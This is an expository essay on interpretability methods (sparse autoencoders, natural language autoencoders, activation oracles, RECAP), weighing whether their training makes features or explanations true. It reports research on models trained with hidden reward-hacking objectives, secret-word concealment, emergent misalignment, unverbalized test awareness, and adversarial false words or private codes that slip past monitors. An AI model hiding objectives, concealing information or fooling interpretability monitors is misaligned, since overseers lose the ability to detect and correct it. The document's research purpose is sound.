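An SAE's encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

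$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$ and is active when $z_j$ is above zero. The standard loss is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the features and is weighted by $\lambda$, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. Developers usually fix the length of every $d_j$ at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its activities smaller. Instead of using a penalty, TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. In a typical experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the activation had 2,304 entries and the SAE had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at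 a time.

Neither term of the loss involves truth, deception or any other concept. The modest form of the thesis applies to $\hat h$, which estimates $h$, but not to an individual $z_j$, which has no target of its own. A feature is a hidden unit of the SAE, which isn't part of the language model.

To label a feature, Korznikov and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated it and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". Another copy of GPT-4o-mini used the description to guess which of 100 texts activated the feature, and its accuracy was the feature's interpretability score. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the language model uses the feature for anything. (Natural language autoencoders, by contrast, rebuild the activation from a written explanation.)

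Users of SAEs often assume that the network builds each activation by adding up a few of its own variables, each with its own direction, and that the SAE's directions match the network's. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features, which might let us check that the model will never lie. Producing that list would require that there be a single correct one and that the SAE's training loss lead to it.

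### Why the sparsity assumption matters

Accurate rebuilding can't pick out the correct list by itself. Locatello and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They asked whether an algorithm could recover the independent factors behind a data set, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture, without labels. Suppose there are two factors, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Now define

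$$u_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any picture that can be computed from $a_1$ and $a_2$ can also be computed from $u_1$ and $u_2$, so we couldn't tell from any amount of data which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to other distributions. Any set of independent factors has infinitely many alternative sets that would produce exactly the same data, and every factor in these alternative sets mixes all the original ones. Choosing between them requires labels or further assumptions about the data and the model.

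For SAEs, the further assumption is sparsity. Suppose that only one of two variables is active at a time, with a value of 1. In the original coordinates, the activation is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the absolute values add up to 1. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, both entries have an absolute value of 0.71, and their sum is 1.41. The penalty on this sum therefore favours the original variables, although both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly. An SAE's success thus depends on whether the network's variables are sparse in the way that the loss rewards, and the theorem doesn't show that SAEs must fail.

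### Feature absorption

This assumption fails in a simple case, when one property always implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the word "short", which always starts with S. Let $f_1$ be a network's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for the word "short", with the two perpendicular and of length 1. The activation is $f_1$ for most words that start with S, and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

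| Dictionary | Active features for "sand" | Active features for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_1$ and $f_2$ |
| $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |

The first dictionary matches the network's variables but needs two active features for "short". The second needs only one, because its feature for "short" has absorbed the direction for "starts with S". The encoder then has to switch off the "starts with S" feature for this word, which it can do by computing $h \cdot (f_1 - f_2)$, which is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

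Suppose 20% of inputs are other words that start with S, and 5% are "short". If every active feature has a value of 1, the average penalties are

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30, \qquad 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25$$

The comparison slightly understates the second dictionary's penalty, because $f_1 + f_2$ has length 1.41. If every direction must have length 1, the merged feature needs an activity of 1.41, and the average penalty is 0.27. That is still lower than 0.30, so training favours the dictionary that misdescribes the network. *C²R* (2026) proves that TopK has the same bias, since merging two features frees a place for another feature.

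Chanin and colleagues first confirmed this with artificial data. The SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged them as in the example.

They then looked at a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model. One of its features seems to detect words that start with S, but it isn't active on "short", even though a linear probe can read the first letter from the same activation. A feature for variants of the word "short" is active instead. Deleting that feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than deleting any other. The effect disappeared if they first removed the feature's "starts with S" component, so the model was getting the letter from that component.

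"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector, because a feature labelled "deception" could work on every example that someone checked and still fail to activate on a common type of deception that has its own feature.

Sparsity can also make an SAE drop the specific concepts and keep the general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a group of related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, and a loss that charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active feature. Suppose $k$ of the concepts are active, and each has a part of size $\alpha$ that it doesn't share with the others. Separate features cost $k\lambda$. A single "fruit" feature costs $\lambda$ plus a rebuilding error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper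 whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. A small change in the penalty on activity could therefore determine whether a dictionary has a feature for bananas or only one for fruit, even if the network stays the same.

### Looking for features we already know

Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200.

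In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%. They found mainly the most common ones, because missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, even if that feature matters to a safety researcher. The artificial directions occurred independently, so the test excluded absorption, which would presumably have made recovery harder.

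### SAEs trained on random networks

Nobody has the correct list of features for a real language model. One alternative is to check whether a measure of SAE quality can distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They did the same with several randomized versions of each model, including one with its weights from before training and one with all its trained weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token, so that the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

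A Llama model labeled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a text. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider for the smallest model, and earlier work on one-layer transformers also found clear differences between trained and random networks.

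In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in the randomized models still responded to only one or a few. For example, a feature in one random network responded to the word "small". Such a feature is easy to label accurately even though the network has learned nothing, because random weights still give each word a recognizable activation, much as the random particle-detector networks kept the lengths of the tracks.

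Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They tested only one family of models and mostly used one model to write the labels.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

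- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, a random projection largely determines when each feature is active, while the decoder learns the directions.

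The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of a Gemma model with two billion weights. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features for a concept; guessing would give 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing selected features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without affecting others, such as its language.

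| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that passing the usual tests therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

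The second conclusion seems right, but "match" is too strong. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models and layers. They also did significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20 of 30.

The soft-frozen baseline also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Both decoder baselines also have a trained encoder, which determines when a feature is active, and the labels depend on that activity. The frozen encoder is therefore a stricter test of the labels, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

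An SAE can score well on the editing test even when it fails other tests. On a Llama model, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance, and its features classified texts no better than chance. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. At least on that layer, we can learn very little about the SAE from a good editing score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

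### Agreement between random seeds

If SAEs recovered a network's own variables, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, then counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. On a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. On a Llama model with eight billion weights and a larger dictionary, they shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had excellent labels, so a clear label doesn't mean that another run would find the same feature.

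Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable picture. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Deleting features that nearly always reappeared damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many that almost never reappeared. They chose this ratio because the unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also had more superficial labels, often about fragments of words.

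Some of the disagreement may come from describing the same thing in different ways. The unstable directions differed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs consistently found the 80 but divided up the plane differently in each run. Similarly, rotating a hidden layer can change its individual units while leaving the layer as a whole the same.

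Agreement between seeds also distinguished random networks from trained ones, which interpretability scores had failed to do. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had convincing labels. Agreement therefore seems a useful test of whether the activations contain structure that SAEs can find repeatedly.

SAEs trained from different seeds can agree on features that aren't the network's own variables. Every seed has the same loss, and the loss favours absorption, so all 96 SAEs could agree on a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short". An SAE's design can also produce agreement. Older SAEs with an L1 penalty agree far more than TopK SAEs do, but reconstruct the activations less accurately. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of another type, archetypal SAEs, to the runs' shared starting weights.

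The percentages also depend on what we count as the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. The first can happen when one SAE has a feature for the letter L and another has separate features for capital and small L. The separate features could have the same direction but would never be active on the same letter. Comparing only directions would count them as one feature, while comparing only activity would count them as unrelated.

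### Training an SAE to preserve the output

An SAE's training target can change while its architecture stays the same. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that reconstructing activations is the wrong goal, because an SAE may use its features to represent details that hardly affect what the network does. They replaced an activation in GPT-2 with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the network. The loss kept the sparsity penalty and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. In another version, the loss also compared the activations in all later layers with the originals.

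In the rent network, the estimate for the flat with the activation (8, 1) is 1,100 euros. An SAE that reconstructed this activation as (10, 0) would have a squared error of 5 under the usual loss, whose target is the activation. If the target were the estimated rent instead, the error would be zero, since $100 \times 10 + 200 \times 0 + 100 = 1{,}100$.

The table compares three SAEs that did similar damage to GPT-2's predictions.

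| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on activations needed more than twice as many active features as the one trained on outputs. This suggests that many of its features represent things GPT-2 computes that have little effect on its next-token prediction. So changing the training target changes what an SAE's features represent, even when the architecture and the network under study stay the same.

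Training SAEs only to preserve the network's output didn't produce a unique list of features either. SAEs trained this way from different seeds learned quite different features, and the activations in later layers were far from the originals. Many different activations can lead to nearly the same output, as with (10, 0) in the rent network, and this target doesn't favour the ones the network normally produces. Adding the later layers' activations to the target made the features consistent across seeds again. Braun and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so their SAEs trained on activations were also fairly consistent.

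### Causal tests and unexpected behaviour

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results and reply that a feature can be informative without belonging to a unique, correct list. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations. We can then test one feature at a time. For example, the label of the "short" feature would have been misleading on its own, but deleting the feature, and then deleting it without its "starts with S" component, showed what the model was using it for.

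Zhang reports a similar test for groups of concepts. Adding a group's shared direction to the activations made the model more likely to name the general category, and subtracting it had the opposite effect, while random directions did neither. This is evidence about the shared direction, not about each feature in the dictionary. In networks trained to solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) likewise found that the dictionaries varied greatly between SAE seeds, with an average similarity of 0.35. A causal measure of where physical information was located stayed stable, but across seeds of the physics network rather than of the SAE, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

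SAEs have also helped researchers investigate unexpected behaviour. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied why training GPT-4o to give bad advice in one area made it behave badly in others. Among the SAE features that had become more active after the training, they found one that also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature's direction to the original model made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the retrained model reduced the misbehaviour. This is better evidence of what the feature means than a label alone, because the researchers used the label to predict a change in behaviour and then observed it.

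Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams uncovered the hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. The result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, but an incomplete dictionary may be good enough for this kind of investigation. A feature that is unexpectedly active gives an investigator something to test, even if another seed would have divided the activations differently. An inactive feature is much weaker evidence, because absorption can keep a feature inactive even on inputs that its label describes.

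## Does training make written explanations of activations true?

An SAE's features have to be labeled after training before anyone can interpret them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips that step by describing each activation in English. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. The descriptions would be more useful if training also made them true.

### From activation to text and back

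An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short text $z$. The reconstructor reads only this text and outputs a vector $R(z)$, its guess at the original activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both copies to reduce the average squared error:

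$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If $\bar h$ is the average activation, then

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructor's error is 30% of the error from always outputting the average.

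The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because its output has a target, $h$. Nobody knows the right text for an activation, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This training can't begin with an ordinary language model, because a model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty discourages the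 verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it learned during the warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a reader, or its meaning to have anything to do with the activation. To see why, take any reversible rule $g$ for rewriting texts, such as swapping "dog" and "recipe" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

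$$R(g^{-1}(g(z))) = R(z)$$

The error stays the same, but a text about a recipe now stands for an activation about a dog. The text is in effect a hidden layer made of words, and we could rotate a hidden layer without changing the output for the same reason. The modest form of the thesis applies to the reconstructed activation but not to the text. The text has a target only during the warm start, and that target is Claude's guess.

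The drift penalty would discourage a swap like this, but only because it favours the warm start's wording, whether or not that wording is true. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

### A changed rhyme and a hidden motive

The texts are still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and read its activation at the line break. The verbalizer's text suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They edited the text to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". Then they reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's own activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded only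 about half the time, and some of the endings were strange.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations produced a vector that made odd answers more common, and random vectors had less effect.

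Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and Claude responds as it would to a prompt with a penalty for even numbers. The activation would then affect Claude's response without being a belief. Claude's preference for even numbers was also fragile, and the experiment didn't appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

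Audits provide a different kind of evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before the reply began, the verbalizer's texts kept referring to Russian, as if the user were secretly a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the NLA.

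In another test, an automated auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The auditor had no access to the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

Some of the texts named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about these flaws. The verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it could have produced the name without using the activation. But texts from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, although those NLAs presumably started with the same knowledge. The texts therefore seem to depend at least partly on the activation.

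Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. For models trained to conceal a secret word, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's. NLAs recovered the word from the difference for most of these models. At detecting models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, NLAs did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

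### False details

Many claims in the same explanations are made up. In the rhyme example, the verbalizer produced the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another Claude model to check claims against the original text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes matched the text, compared with 28% about named people and things and 24% about details. False claims were usually related to the topic, such as the title of a Korean chronicle that a passage on Korean history didn't mention. The researchers advise users to look for recurring themes and to confirm them by other means.

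Deleting a true claim increased the reconstructor's error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a relevant false claim also increased it more than deleting an irrelevant one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor's error depends on how close a claim is to the right region of activation space, not on whether the claim is true, and that true claims are the closest on average. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which fits their argument.

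They also distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it. Suppose an explanation contains two claims, that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B by feeding candidate explanations to the reconstructor and comparing the results with the real activation. The NLA's own explanation gave a closer match than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points.

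Replacing one word with a false one, such as "trademark" with "copyright", increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by an average of 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees off, so a single false word makes almost no difference to its accuracy.

The 60.2% figure may exaggerate the problem, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own explanation was true. Many claims in these explanations are false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would bring the result closer to chance.

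### Changing only the warm start

If reconstruction doesn't make the text true, any truth in it may come from the warm start. A replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing only what Claude wrote at that stage. It used Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With normal descriptions from Claude, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

In the first variation, every description ended with the Roman senator Cato's remark that Carthage must be destroyed. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 iterations. The explanations could be at most 150 tokens long, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

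Next, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to Carthage's merchant networks. This was only slightly harder to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned Carthage, neither with affection, and one of those was about Carthage College.

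In the third variation, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and ended with the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop required silk and glue, but it gave the last word correctly.

To compare the two NLAs, Claude Opus 4.8 split their explanations of 1,000 new snippets into separate claims and judged whether each was true of the text.

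| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false explanations ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the other NLA, but its claims were still only about one-eleventh as likely to be true. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more accurate but made the other NLA's claims much less accurate, even as the reconstructions improved.

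False text can lead to a good reconstruction, perhaps partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly, even when it invented everything else. Another NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after a warm start that used only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the end of the snippet. So a little accurate text may account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy.

The falsehoods may also have been informative. Claude's story about Portuguese fishing villages was wrong, but it was the kind of story Claude would write about a textile workshop, not a cake recipe. A reconstructor that has seen enough such stories can learn which activations they go with, so systematic falsehoods are as useful to it as true statements.

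The loss checks the text only through a second model, which adapts to whatever the verbalizer writes. It pushes the verbalizer to drop words that don't vary with the activation, but not to correct false claims that carry information about the activation. This is why Carthage disappeared and the false claims remained.

The two NLAs had the same architecture, the same loss and almost the same final FVE. They started reinforcement learning from different weights, and those weights largely determined how often their claims were true. This is a clear counterexample to the strong form of the thesis, at least for the text in the middle.

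The percentages may not generalize. The experiment used one fairly small model and a small data set, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims. Anthropic also found no comparable decline in accuracy during training. The judge was itself a language model, and although it was told to give partial credit generously, another judge might score the same claims differently. It also compared claims with the text rather than with the activation, so if Qwen had misread a passage, an accurate account of its activation could count as false.

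In practice, nobody would deliberately start an NLA from false descriptions. But Claude's descriptions of a model's plans or beliefs are guesses that nobody can check against the text, and they could be systematically wrong. The experiment gives little reason to expect that reinforcement learning would correct them.

### Questions with known answers

Activation oracles do have a target for the text. An oracle is a copy of a language model that receives activations and a question and learns to answer in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, such as the tone it should adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point where the activations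 came from.

The modest form of the thesis applies to an oracle's answers, since training compares them with known answers. But the known answers come from the surrounding text, and safety researchers mostly want to ask about things the text doesn't settle. Using an oracle for those questions relies on its training generalizing to them.

The oracles generalize to some extent. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The researchers also trained three open models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. However, the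 oracles were often wrong, and they were not trained to express doubt.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes oracles that gave answers too vague to be wrong, then confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which is that an oracle can recover the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

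Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this by changing the training questions. Another language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first. Replacing one set of training questions with these raised the oracle's score on a suite of tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Further changes, including the use of activations from several layers, raised it to 0.44. The improved oracles still often made things up. Asking the same question repeatedly can help. In one test on secret words, single answers were right 47% of the time, but when at least eight of ten attempts agreed, the shared answer was right 94% of the time. Only about a fifth of cases reached that level of agreement.

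Starting weights matter for oracles too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle built from a model trained to conceal a word was very poor at recovering that word from the same model's activations. The concealment training seems to have left the oracle either unable to identify the word or trained not to name it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that NLAs have one advantage over oracles here. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks its user is Russian suggests an answer, while an NLA's explanation can mention Russian without that hint.

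Neither method can be checked against a reliable record of what a model believes. Anthropic's NLA produced explanations suggesting that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower such rates. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only encoded whether a prompt looked artificial would produce the same pattern.

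Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, came closer to having a known answer to check explanations against. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using ten probes, 22 readouts from a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. None of these predicted it reliably. They didn't test NLAs, which would be a useful next experiment.

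### Training the model to be readable

All these methods train a reader and leave the model alone. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, proposes training the model itself so that chosen information stays decodable. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear outputs to a hidden layer during training and adds their loss to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen information}}$$

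Here $w$ is the weight on the added loss. The targets come from the text, for example whether a certain word occurred recently. A newly trained probe then checks the layer, because the model and the added outputs may have adapted to each other in a way that no other probe could use.

To support this, Dingeto first audited the released Qwen NLA. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction raised its score, but mainly because it learned to write its sentences differently.

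In artificial stories, where the correct content of every activation was known, ordinary NLA training produced private codes in all five runs. These were false words that the reconstruction depended on, and a reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer couldn't use them. Fraser-Taliente et al. and Denamganaï found little sign of private codes in their NLAs, where paraphrasing an explanation usually did little harm, so the artificial setting may encourage such codes.

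After RECAP training, the codes disappeared from the artificial setting, and new verbalizers described the chosen information almost perfectly. Next-token loss rose by 0.001. The results were more modest on a Pythia model with 160 million weights. New probes separated texts with and without a chosen word with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.78 without RECAP. But only 44–46% of the words that a new verbalizer reported were in the text, up from 6%. An NLA may therefore describe information incorrectly even when that information is easy to decode.

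A probe can then check the verbalizer. Dingeto simulated an adversary that inserted false words into explanations, picking those that lowered the reconstruction score least. These words barely changed the score, but a probe on the RECAP model still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model performed at chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

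When the added target covered 512 mostly rare words, the added outputs could achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a new probe found that nothing had become decodable. Giving present and absent words equal weight in the loss fixed this. The information also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the added loss, so developers would have to keep training with that loss.

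RECAP gives part of a hidden layer its own training target, which hidden layers normally lack, but this doesn't make the model use the information the target adds. When Dingeto patched the layer that held the chosen information, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

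## Does a component get its meaning from its training history or from its present use?

Suppose a unit in an image network is active on every picture of a horse and on some pictures of cows taken at night. If correlation alone determines what the unit represents, it represents "a horse, or a cow at night" and is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It affects any theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with, because each apparent error counts as part of what the state represents.

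*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, applies the problem to research on network internals. Researchers often look for a direction that is active if and only if horses are present. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, the direction it uses for horses will fail this test and may look as if it responds to several unrelated things. A probe could find a direction that tracks horses more accurately than the one the network relies on, and researchers might mistakenly choose it instead.

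A commenter on the dialogue replies that error is just bad prediction. On this view, someone who sees the cow and gives even odds to brown fur and to black and white patches isn't mistaken, and "horse or cow at night" fairly describes their state. A flashlight would prove someone wrong if they confidently expected a horse. We could apply this to a network by checking what its later layers compute from the unit. But the later prediction can be wrong only if it is about something, and in a trained network the chain of predictions ends at an output that training compared with a target. For a language model, that target is the next token. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay with "the earth is flat" may have predicted the text perfectly, so to call the sentence an error, we need a reason to treat it as a claim about the earth.

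### Functions from history

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics explains error in the same way. A state represents horses if its function is to indicate horses, and it misrepresents when it is active and no horse is present. A state's function can also be to bring something about, as with a motor command, and then the error is in the action.

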